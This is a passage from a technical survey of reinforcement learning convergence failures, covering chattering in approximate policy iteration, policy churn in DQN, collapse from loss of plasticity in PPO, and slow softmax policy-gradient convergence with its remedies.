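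Dimitri Bertsekas describes the same behaviour in approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and switching to the greedy policy. His survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "chattering" to mean that the parameters converge while the policy oscillates. He warns that the oscillating policies may not be good and that there is often no way to check how far they are from the best. Oscillation occurs even in very simple problems with a few states.

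Aggregation, where groups of states share a value, is an exception under special conditions. Gordon's example also groups states, but its shared value depends on which route the robot prefers.

Q-learning is sometimes safer than SARSA. In some two-state problems, with the same features and exploration, Q-learning settles on one policy while SARSA slides to a boundary between two policies.

Since the switching comes from a jump in behaviour, one remedy is to make the policy change smoothly with the parameters. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which shares its title with a 2008 paper by Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, shows that SARSA converges with probability one if the policy's Lipschitz constant is small enough, so that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the action probabilities. For SARSA to approximate the optimal values,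 exploration must also fade to zero, as with a table. This conflicts with the smoothness condition, because a nearly greedy policy has to change sharply where the estimated values of two actions cross.

Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, dropped the requirement that the Lipschitz constant be small. They studied a version of SARSA that returns the parameters to a fixed ball whenever they leave it, and proved a rate of convergence to a region inside the ball. If the rewards are not too large, this region is much smaller than the ball. The parameters may still keep moving within the region forever.

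### Keeping linear Q-learning bounded

Recent proofs for Q-learning itself rely on exploration that stays close to the greedy policy. Meyn reports in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* that the projected Bellman equation has a solution if the values are linear in the features and the agent explores with a form of ε-greedy policy whose ε is small enough. Such a solution is necessary for convergence but does not guarantee it.

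A 2025 proof shows that unmodified linear Q-learning also converges, in mean square, to a bounded set under a related rule, in which the robot mixes uniformly random actions with Boltzmann exploration and the Boltzmann part becomes less sensitive to θ as θ grows. When the parameters are very large, the rewards are negligible compared with the estimates, and the data come mostly from the greedy policy used in the targets. The updates then shrink the parameters, as they did in the on-policy version of the example with w and 2w.

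Lee and Lim instead assume that the proportions of the data stay fixed as the parameters change. Each average update then multiplies the error by a matrix, which can change between updates because the maximum can select different actions. Their test uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth rate per step that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If this radius is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it exponentially. The test is conservative because it covers sequences that the algorithm would never produce.

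In the first two-state problem, passing this test would guarantee the best policy, because the optimal values solve the equation for any proportions of data. Data from purely random moves fail the test. It does not apply to the ε-greedy runs, because their proportions of data change with the policy, and this change creates the bad attractors.

Computing targets from an older copy of the parameters, refreshed every m updates, can also stabilise the algorithm. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves that the average updates then converge to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation for every sufficiently large m, if the step size is in a suitable range and repeated least-squares fitting passes the same kind of test. Earlier guarantees often needed regularisation, which changes the solution, or left an error term.

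The condition on repeated fitting is important. In Lee and Lim's example, ordinary updates reach the solution in one step, but refreshing the copy every third update multiplies the error by about −1.44 per refresh, so the weight diverges. In the example with estimates w and 2w, the estimates diverge for every m.

The three runs that ended in different places also used an older copy of the parameters, refreshed every eight updates. With shrinking step sizes, the parameters eventually change so little in eight updates that the copy is almost identical to them, so the possible limits are the same as without the copy. Lee's result is compatible with this because it concerns a constant step size and long gaps between refreshes.

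Convergence to a solution of the projected Bellman equation does not by itself determine how good the greedy policy at that solution is. Boundedness is even less informative about the policy, because the condition on G doesn't involve the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the best policy the worst, but would not change G or the boundedness guarantee.

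## Deep networks on Atari games: policies that keep changing and can collapse

A deep network learns its own features from raw input, such as the pixels of a game screen, whereas linear methods need features chosen in advance. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind combined such a network with Q-learning and trained it to play Atari video games. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes recent screen images as input and outputs one estimated value per joystick action. It stores past moves in a replay buffer. Each update adjusts the parameters to move the network's estimates towards the Q-learning targets for a small random batch of those moves, typically 32. An older copy of the parameters, called the target network, supplies the estimates used in the targets.

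DQN has all three parts of the deadly triad, and the convergence proofs for tables and linear features don't cover it. It often reaches high scores anyway, but its greedy policy never seems to stop changing. Other deep networks have learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued.

### One update changes the greedy action in many states

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how fast the greedy policy changes. When the target network was exactly one update behind the main network, they took a batch of states from the replay buffer and counted those in which the two networks gave the highest value to different actions. They ran two agents three times on each of 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a variant of DQN with 1.7 million parameters. R2D2 has 5.5 million parameters, a memory for earlier frames, and batches 80 times as large. On average,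 a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

On average, one DoubleDQN update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. A run makes about ten million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes roughly a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000.

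Many of these changes seem to go back and forth within a limited set of states. For R2D2, the current policy generally differed only a little more from the policy 100 updates later than from the policy 20 updates later. The difference levelled off at between 20% and 60% of states in most games.

### Where the churn comes from

Unlike an entry in a table, almost every parameter of a network affects almost every estimate. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the side effect of a small update on another state-action pair as

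change ≈ step size × error at the updated pair × overlap,

where the overlap is the inner product of the two pairs' gradients. Suppose the network's estimates at the yard gate are 6.00 for the road and 5.98 for the canal. The algorithm then updates a different state, where the error is 1, with a step size of 0.1. If the overlap is 0.5 for the canal and 0.2 for the road, the canal's estimate rises to 6.03 and the road's to 6.02. The greedy action at the gate has changed, although the update contained no data about the gate.

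Schaul and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Duplicate actions.** If the switches were mostly between actions with the same effect, churn would be an artefact. But when they gave R2D2 three copies of every action, the switches did not concentrate among the copies.
- **Changing data.** After 50 million frames of normal training, they froze a copy of the policy and let it collect all further data. The network that continued to learn from these data still had high churn.
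- **Moving targets.** Replacing the bootstrapped targets with the returns that actually followed made little difference.

Training only the last layer, which makes the learner linear, reduced churn sharply, and training more layers increased it. The paper also uses this result to argue against chattering as an explanation for churn. Chattering is the switching at the borders of greedy regions that linear features can cause. Larger networks can represent the values better, so they should chatter less.

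Close action values contribute to churn. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest had much less of it. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect all states. The noise would explain why churn persists at a constant step size, just as a table entry keeps fluctuating. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, churn fell to zero as the step size did.

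### Why the return hardly moves

In Pong, DoubleDQN still changed about 5% of its greedy actions per update after its score had levelled off, arguably at the optimum. The number of changed actions matters much less than where the changes occur, because a policy's regret is the expected discounted sum, over its moves, of the true value of the best action minus that of the action taken. If gamma is 0.99 and a tenth of the moves are each 0.01 worse than the best action, the regret is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1. If the same moves were each worse by 1, the regret would be 10.

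Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value in every state a null space. The two equal canal paths in the yard give one example. They tested whether churn stays within such a set using Catch, a game with a falling ball and a paddle. The game is small enough for exact calculation. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most changes were in states where the choice made no difference, and changes in the critical states became rarer.

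Low churn isn't a sign of success either. In the game Freeway, one DoubleDQN run reached a high score and two collapsed to zero, and the two failed runs had much less churn.

### Is churn useful?

Schaul and colleagues argue that churn helps the agent explore. DoubleDQN normally makes a random move with probability 0.01. When they set this probability to zero after the first 2% of training, the agent still learned well in many games. When they instead let the target network choose the moves, so that the acting policy changed only once every 7,500 updates, performance sometimes fell. With both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

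This may be because a greedy agent often undoes an isolated random move on its next turn, whereas a changed policy can follow a different course for several moves. Churn also tends to switch the agent to actions whose estimated values are close to the best, which helps in games where a bad move is fatal.

However, R2D2 without random moves did worse in about half of the games. DoubleDQN also kept most of the benefit when its acting policy changed only about once every 1,000 updates. Even if churn is a useful way to explore, DQN produces far more of it than is needed.

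Tang and Berseth focus on the harm churn causes. In an actor-critic method, an update to the critic also changes its estimates for states outside the batch. The actor follows the slope of those estimates, so its next update goes in a slightly wrong direction. That update also changes the actor's choices in other states, which the critic uses to compute its next targets. Tang and Berseth call this loop the chain effect of churn. They derive the resulting errors for two consecutive updates and argue more informally that the errors can build up over a run.

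Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and adds a penalty to the training objective for the difference between the network's current outputs on those states and its outputs before the latest update. With DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN reduced churn and raised the return, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

The largest reported gains were for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, on simulated walking robots. After 10 million steps with networks four times the usual width, the average return over six runs rose from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged "ant", from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid, and from 3,795 to 4,668 for a two-legged walker.

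These results show that the penalty helps, but they are weaker evidence for the chain effect itself. Tang and Berseth also tested the penalty on IQL, an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset and never uses its policy to train its value networks, so there is no loop to break. Penalising policy churn still raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, though some of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from steadier outputs.

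The two studies are compatible because a method could remove most of the churn and still leave enough for exploration. Neither study establishes how much churn is best for a given game.

### Different policies from separate runs

Churn is change within a run, but the final policies of separate runs can also differ a lot, even when their returns are similar. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) reduce these differences by making the policy more random wherever the value estimates are unreliable.

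They start from Boltzmann policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature T sets how random the policy is. Suppose one run values two actions at 6.0 and 5.9, and another run has the values reversed. Greedy policies from these runs would never agree. At a temperature of 0.1, the first run takes the first action 73% of the time and the second run takes it 27% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 52.5% and 47.5%.

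In general, if no value estimate differs between the runs by more than Δ, the logarithm of any action's probability differs by at most 2Δ/T. The action's own value and the sum that normalizes the probabilities each contribute at most Δ/T. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, is an average of these log differences, so it is also at most 2Δ/T. Raising T in proportion to Δ therefore keeps the divergence below a fixed limit.

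A single run has no access to the other run's estimates, so the practical method, QED, trains two critics within each run and uses the difference between their estimates as a proxy for Δ. As this difference shrinks, the temperature falls and the policy becomes more deterministic.

Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task and two base algorithms. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and the return did not fall when the setting was well chosen. The strictest settings lowered the return by more than 10% with one base algorithm and by about 5% with the other, which is designed to handle unfamiliar actions. With that second algorithm, QED also reduced the uncertainty in the average return by up to half.

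The distance between the actions that the policies took fell too. The KL figure alone could be misleading, because more random policies are closer together by definition. In one task, three ordinary runs produced three different gaits for a simulated cheetah, while three QED runs all began with the same wide jump. QED learns more slowly, and on tasks with many joints, runs often still differ substantially. These experiments don't test its effect on churn within a run.

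### Good policies that later collapse

Some networks can churn for millions of updates without losing return, but others lose nearly all of it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk, keeping the task the same for 50 million steps. Averaged over 30 runs, the return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

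Most of the network's units had become dormant, its weights had kept growing, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn. Loss of plasticity is hard to isolate in reinforcement learning, because a worse policy also collects worse data. They therefore trained image classifiers on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks, where the data don't depend on the learner. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did only slightly better than a linear model, or worse than one.

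Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found similar collapses in three of six Atari games, with training runs of 100 million frames, and in three of four simulated robot tasks, with runs of 5 million. PPO makes several passes over each batch of data it collects. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but runs with fewer passes also collapsed if training lasted long enough.

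As training continued, the inputs to the units in the last hidden layer grew larger and the units' outputs became less varied. Eventually most of these units were dead, which for the common ReLU type means they output zero in every state. The policy then depended only on constant terms in the output layer, so it chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities whatever was on the screen. Policy entropy was therefore high, and someone who watched only for low entropy would have missed the failure.

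To guard against sudden changes, PPO stops pushing an action's probability further once an update has moved it too far from its value at the start of the batch, usually to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8 times that value. This safeguard applies to each state separately and fails when states share nearly all of their features.

Suppose only one unit is still active, with output 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of an action to 1/(1 + e^(−θ × output)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5 in both states, so the limit is 0.6. State y reaches the limit at θ ≈ 0.20 and stops contributing to the increase in θ. Updates from state x keep raising θ until it reaches about 0.41, where the probability in y is 0.69, well above the limit. Moalla and colleagues found that such violations became extreme around the collapse, when the safeguard was most needed.

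The collapse is also hard to reverse. A dead ReLU unit passes no gradient back, so its incoming weights stop changing. If the whole layer is dead, the weights below it are at a fixed point whatever their values, and further updates can only adjust the one set of action probabilities that the policy uses in every state. Unlike the poor attractors of linear Q-learning, these fixed points persist even when it is clear from the data that other actions are better.

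### Remedies

Some remedies try to keep the network from reaching this state. Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the inputs to the hidden units from one batch to the next, and the collapses disappeared in Phoenix and NameThisGame. Changing how the Adam optimiser averages past gradients improved the features but did not prevent collapse. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PPO's return also declined gradually in several but not all robot tasks, and that a hard limit on the size of the weights let it keep improving.

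Other methods revive units that have stopped contributing. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. These resets change a dead layer's weights even when the gradient is zero, so the layer is no longer a fixed point. In the ant task, continual backpropagation worked best with a slight penalty on large weights. A weight penalty alone reduced the decline but kept the weights so small that the policy could not settle on good behaviour.

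Resetting a unit completely is itself a disturbance. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) instead moves each unit's weights a small fraction of the way towards fresh random values. The fraction is largest for the units that receive the smallest gradients, and by default it is at most 1.5% at a time. McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated ant with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the return fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. Every method reached a peak of at least about 6,000 and the lowest possible return was about −2,000, so a fall of 8,000 means losing nearly everything a typical policy had gained.

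None of the 15 runs with partial resets collapsed, while every other method had some collapses. With plain Adam, the average return ended below zero. The comparison depends somewhat on how large a fall counts as a collapse. At a threshold of 4,000, Adam and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of their runs, and partial resets still had no collapses. At a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods had none either.

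On a sequence of three MinAtar games, partial resets ended with a typical return of 52.3, compared with 15.0 for the best alternative and 1.9 for Adam. But there were only five runs, and the results for partial resets varied widely. McCutcheon and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements don't fully identify why the method works. Collecting more data before each round of updates also delayed the collapse under Adam, but it only slowed the buildup of dormant units.

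An experiment can miss the problem if it ends too early. When McCutcheon and colleagues trained on ten fixed robot-arm tasks for 2 million steps each, all the methods performed about equally well. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment, the ant that later failed in every episode was still improving after 2 million steps.

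## Policy gradient on a three-armed bandit: guaranteed convergence that can take very long

Value-based methods with shared features can settle on a bad policy or never settle. By contrast, policy gradient with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action converges to the best policy from any starting point. However, convergence can take so long that this guarantee has little practical value, even in a problem as simple as a three-armed bandit.

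That problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has a single state, in which the learner picks one of several actions (arms) and receives a reward. The episode then ends, so the expected return is the average reward.

### Rare actions learn slowly

A softmax policy gives each arm a a parameter θₐ and chooses it with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

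Let J be the expected reward, the sum of π(b)r(b) over all arms. Per unit of increase in θₐ, π(a) rises by π(a)(1 − π(a)) and the probability of every other arm b falls by π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,[\,r(a) - J\,].$$

The term in brackets is the arm's advantage, its reward minus the current average reward. The factor π(a) appears because a low-probability arm contributes little to that average, so policy gradient updates it slowly even if it is the best arm.

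Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, compared two starting policies on a bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The starts differ only in which of the two better arms has a probability of 0.05 and which has 0.01. With the paper's step size of 0.4, the first update is:

| Start | Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in θ | New probability |
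|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.847 | +0.0169 | 0.0518 |
| Good | 2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.747 | +0.0030 | 0.0102 |
| Good | 3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.053 | −0.0199 | 0.9380 |
| Bad | 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | +0.0034 | 0.0102 |
| Bad | 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | +0.0150 | 0.0516 |
| Bad | 3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0184 | 0.9382 |

From the good start, arm 1's probability is about 97% after 100 updates. From the bad start, arm 1 has the largest advantage, but arm 2's parameter rises 4.4 times as fast because arm 2 is five times as likely.

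Arms 1 and 2 both gain probability at first, because arm 3 is losing it. Arm 1 reaches about 3% after 40 updates, then starts to lose probability to arm 2. By update 150, arm 2 has about 97%, and arm 1 keeps shrinking until it reaches about 0.4% near update 2,000. The average reward is now almost 0.9, so the advantage of arm 1 is only 0.1, and its parameter rises by about 0.00015 per update. Mei and colleagues found that the policy needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from arm 2. Meanwhile, the return stays close to 0.9, a kind of plateau also seen in deep networks.

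Arm 3 prolongs the detour. While it is still likely enough compared with arm 1, it keeps the average reward below 0.9, so arm 2 has a positive advantage. The detour ends only when arm 3 is much less likely than arm 1. Mei and colleagues show that once π(1)/π(3) exceeds (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)), which is 4 here, the probability of arm 1 can only rise. If arm 2's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio would have to exceed 44.5.

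The policy that always picks arm 2 is a fixed point because all three gradients are zero there, but it is unstable. It attracts paths coming from arm 3 and repels them towards arm 1. The only attractor is the policy that always picks arm 1, and its basin contains every policy that gives arm 1 a positive probability.

### The convergence theorem

Mei and colleagues proved a bound on the regret after t updates with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a step size of 0.4:

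$$\text{regret} \le \frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best arm ever has during the run. This lowest probability is always positive, but it depends on the start. If all K arms start out equally likely, c is 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t, or 45/t for three arms. From the bad start, c is about 0.0037, so the bound guarantees a regret below 0.01 only after more than 30 million updates. The run itself needs roughly 8,000.

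Improving on the 1/t rate requires changing the algorithm. Near the best policy, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the regret, so each update removes a smaller fraction of the remaining regret. Halving the regret takes about as many further updates as the run has already used. Mei and colleagues proved a matching lower bound on the regret of Δ²/(6t) for large t, where Δ is the reward gap between the two best arms. The parameters never converge, because a softmax policy reaches a probability of 1 only when the parameters are infinitely far apart.

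The result extends to problems with many states if the policy has a separate parameter for each state-action pair. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a theorem by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that exact policy gradient with a constant step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8 converges to the best return in every state. The rate is again 1/t, with a constant that depends on the run.

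This theorem assumes that training episodes can start in every state. Otherwise the guarantee can fail, because the gradient is zero for any state the policy never visits, so training never corrects a bad choice there. Mei and colleagues give an example in which such a suboptimal policy is an attractor.

An experiment by Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) shows how such failures may look in practice. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, they ran exact gradient ascent in a 5 × 5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. Every episode started in the same square. About 25% of random initial policies ended at the smaller reward, in a region where the gradient was negligible. A finite run can't show whether those policies were stuck permanently or would have escaped after a much longer run.

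### Sampled rewards

In practice the exact gradient is unavailable, so the algorithm draws one arm and observes the reward R. It then adds α(1 − π)R to that arm's parameter and subtracts απR from each other arm's parameter, where α is the step size and π is the current probability of the arm whose parameter is being changed. On average, this update equals the exact one.

As one arm's probability approaches 1, both these changes and the noise shrink towards zero. The policy can therefore settle even with a constant step size, whereas a Q-learning table would keep fluctuating. The policy does not settle on the wrong arm, however. If a run drew only arm 2, the other arms' combined probability would fall roughly as 1/n over n draws. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the run will eventually draw another arm.

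*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) reviews what is known about this version. Mei and others proved in 2024 that it converges to a unique best arm with probability one at any constant step size. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves the same in a continuous-time model if no two arms have the same average reward.

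The speed of convergence is more sensitive to the step size. With small steps, total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. Baudry and colleagues showed in 2025 that regret can grow faster than that if the step size exceeds the reward gap between the two best arms. In the three-armed example the gap is 0.1, so a step size of 0.4 would be too large to guarantee logarithmic regret.

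A related method trains a policy on its own outputs, weighted by reward. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that this method also converges to the best arm of a softmax bandit and learns on two distinct time scales. Data from a different policy can speed up learning under certain conditions.

### A chain that takes exponentially long

A bandit run can lose thousands of updates to one detour. With many states, the detours can build on one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with |S| states in which exact policy gradient needs at least

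$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average regret down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the environment. The best return from almost every state is close to 1, so a regret of 0.07 is a modest target.

The setup does not look unfavourable, since all actions start out equally likely, training starts in every state with equal probability, and no state has more than three actions. The theorem requires a discount factor γ above 0.96, a number of states at least proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶, and a step size below (1 − γ)²/5. This range of step sizes includes all those in the convergence theorem for many states.

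The central part of the environment is a chain. In each state s of the chain, the learner can:

- stop and collect about 0.5;
- collect slightly less, with a small chance of moving two places back along the chain instead of stopping;
- continue to the previous state for no immediate reward.

Continuing is always the best action, but it leads to a return of almost 1 only if the policy already makes good choices in the earlier states. Until then, continuing gives a lower return than stopping, so the gradient lowers the probability of continuing.

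Suppose state s − 2 takes T updates to learn. During this time, e^θ for continuing from state s falls to about T^(−1/2). Once state s − 2 is good, the small chance of moving there makes the second action better than stopping, and e^θ for stopping falls to a similarly low level. The updates in each state add up to zero, so the three parameters do too. Since two of them are near −½ log T, the third must be near log T. The probability of continuing is then about T^(−1/2)/T = T^(−1.5).

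An action with that probability needs about T^1.5 updates to recover, for the same reason that arm 1 recovered slowly in the bandit. State s therefore takes about T^1.5 updates, state s + 2 takes about that number raised to the power 1.5, and so on. Ignoring constant factors, if one state takes a million updates, the states two, four and six places later take about 10⁹, 3 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰ updates. At a million updates per second, the last of these would take more than five million years.

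Both theorems apply to this environment, so policy gradient converges to the best policy and the regret is at most a constant divided by t. But the constant contains 1/c², and c, the lowest probability that any best action ever has, can be extremely small. A proof that an algorithm reaches the optimum therefore doesn't show that it gets there in a usable time. The lower bound is a worst case, with rewards that Li and colleagues designed to produce the delays, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

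### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy to the objective. In a bandit, this has the same effect as adding −τ log π(a) to each arm's reward, so an arm's bonus grows as its probability falls. At the lowest point of the bad run, a bonus with τ = 0.1 would raise the effective advantage of arm 1 from 0.10 to about 0.66.

The bonus also moves the fixed point to the policy where π(a) is proportional to e^(r(a)/τ), which gives every arm a positive probability. With exact gradients, the policy approaches this point exponentially fast instead of at the 1/t rate. Mei and colleagues show that each update multiplies a measure of the distance to it by at most 1 − ητ × (the lowest action probability).

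The drawback is that the policy converges to a biased limit. With τ = 0.1, the three arms end at probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001, and the regret stays at 0.027. With τ = 0.02, the remaining regret is only 0.0007, but the lowest probability in the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the guaranteed rate becomes useless.

One way around this is to use the bonus until the best arm is the most likely one and then switch it off. The constant c is then at least 1/K whatever the initial policy, but it is hard to know when to switch. Another option is to reduce τ gradually, for which Mei and colleagues have only partial results. In the grid experiment, Ahmed and colleagues found that a decaying bonus lowered the share of runs that ended at a suboptimal policy from about 25% to zero. Since the gradients were exact, better sampling can't explain this, so the bonus must have changed the return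 landscape.

With sampled gradients, the bonus keeps the learner trying every arm. But it depends only on an arm's current probability, not on how much the learner has learned about that arm, so the learner also keeps drawing arms that are clearly bad. Because the policy stays random, the gradient noise no longer fades, and with a constant step size the policy keeps fluctuating around a biased point.

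### The natural gradient

The natural gradient rescales the update according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy, this removes the factor π(a), so θₐ changes by the step size times the advantage. Cen and Chi (2023) point out in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that this is equivalent to multiplying each probability by an exponential of the action's value and then normalising.

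In the bandit, each update with a step size of 0.4 multiplies π(1)/π(2) by e^(0.4 × 0.1), however small π(1) is. From the bad start, arm 1 becomes as likely as arm 2 after about 40 updates, and the regret falls below 0.01 after about 95.

For many states and a start with equal probabilities, Cen and Chi give the bound

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ updates} \le \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\log |A|}{\eta} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

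where |A| is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear, so the natural gradient has no exponential delay in the chain environment. This result also assumes exact gradients.

With sampled rewards, removing the factor π(a) can cause a run to draw the same arm forever. A simple unbiased estimate of the rewards divides the observed reward by the probability of the arm drawn and sets the estimates for the other arms to zero. Suppose the three arms start equally likely and the first draw is arm 2. With a step size of 0.4, its parameter rises by 0.4 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.08 and its probability jumps from 33% to 60%. Every further draw of arm 2 adds at least 0.36, so the combined probability of the other arms falls exponentially. Its sum over all draws is therefore finite, so the run may never draw another arm. The chance of drawing arm 2 at every step, including the first, is about 8%.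 A smaller constant step size lowers this chance but doesn't remove it.

Combining the two changes avoids this lock-in, but the bias from the entropy term remains. With τ = 0.1, this term stops the parameter of arm 2 from rising much above 9, so the other arms keep a combined probability of about 0.02%. Cen and Chi report that, with exact gradients, the combination also converges exponentially, with each update multiplying the error by 1 − ητ regardless of the number of states.

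### When the worse policy becomes an attractor

So far, always choosing a suboptimal arm has been unstable under exact gradients, because the better arm keeps its advantage however rarely the policy chooses it. This can change if the policy relies on a learned representation. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the worse policy is a true attractor.

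The task has two steps. The policy first chooses branch E with probability p or branch S with probability 1 − p. Two of three signals then become active, and a controller must reproduce their values. The squared error reduces the reward. On branch S, the active pair is equally likely to be signals 1 and 3 or signals 2 and 3. On branch E, it is signals 1 and 3 or signals 1 and 2. Branch E also gives a base reward of 0.5.

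The representation stores the three signals in only two dimensions, so some signals must overlap. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. The best arrangement is for signals that never occur together to share a direction. A policy that always chooses S therefore leads to a representation that merges signals 1 and 2. If the policy then chooses E, it can't distinguish these two signals when both are active.

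| Representation fitted to | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

With the first representation, E is the worse choice, so the policy gradient correctly moves towards S. But a policy that always chose E would earn 0.5 instead of 0 if the representation were refitted, still with two dimensions.

If the representation always fits the current data as well as possible, the natural gradient gives

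$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,[\,0.5 - D(p)\,],$$

where D(p) is the error on E minus the error on S. D is 1 when p is below about 0.38 and −1 when p is above about 0.62, and it falls steadily in between. It equals 0.5 at p ≈ 0.44, which is an unstable fixed point. If p starts below this value, it falls to 0, and if it starts above, it rises to 1. The ordinary gradient has the same two attractors and the same border.

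The return, measured with the refitted representation, rises along both kinds of path, from about −0.20 at the border to 0 at the S end and 0.5 at the E end. The return therefore rises throughout a run, even one that ends in the trap.

Continued exploration isn't enough to prevent the trap. Shi and colleagues prove that it remains when the policy must choose each branch with a minimum probability below 0.38, because branch E still supplies too little of the data to change the best representation. The trap also remains if the representation adapts gradually instead of instantly, though this result covers only training that starts near the trap. A separately trained controller narrows the range of base rewards that produce a trap.

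Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on the task with PPO, using 100 runs for each starting policy. With two dimensions, only 4 of the runs that started with p = 0.095 ended up preferring E, compared with all 100 that started with p = 0.86. The average return was 0.131 higher for the runs that started with p = 0.86. With 64 dimensions, every run ended up preferring E from either starting policy.

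### Ways out of the trap

Extra capacity removes this trap, but Shi and colleagues also looked for remedies that keep the network the same size. One is to keep old data from both branches in the training set, so that the representation continues to fit the neglected branch. They prove that this works if the best action keeps a large enough share of the training weight. In the two-step task, E needs about 44% of the weight even when the policy never chooses it. Stored data split equally between the branches must therefore make up about 87% of the training data. The policy then converges to E, but the representation is still partly fitted to S, so the return can stay below 0.5.

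The effects of other remedies depend on their strength. A strong penalty on overlapping signals removes the trap, while a weak one changes the representation but can leave the trap in place. A weak entropy bonus makes the policy visit E more often but doesn't separate the two merged signals. A strong entropy bonus leaves a single attractor at a mixture of both branches, which may not have the highest return.

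In a longer version of the task with four stages, two-dimensional agents often failed before they could collect data from the later stages. Shi and colleagues let some agents temporarily start at all four stages. The average final return rose from 0.47 to 1.23, with gains in all 20 pairs of runs. It also rose in all 20 pairs when the encoder was frozen, so a better representation can't be the only reason for the improvement.

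Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. In a grid where the agent must find a key and open a door, starting some episodes at later stages raised the success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a simulated hopping task, balancing the stored data across phases of the movement raised TD-MPC2's return from 177 to 206 but lowered SAC's from 40 to 29. A light overlap penalty helped both algorithms, but a penalty ten times stronger cut TD-MPC2's return to 103. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these gains don't show that superposition caused the original shortfall.

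## A mouse-and-cheese gridworld: policies that settle in stages

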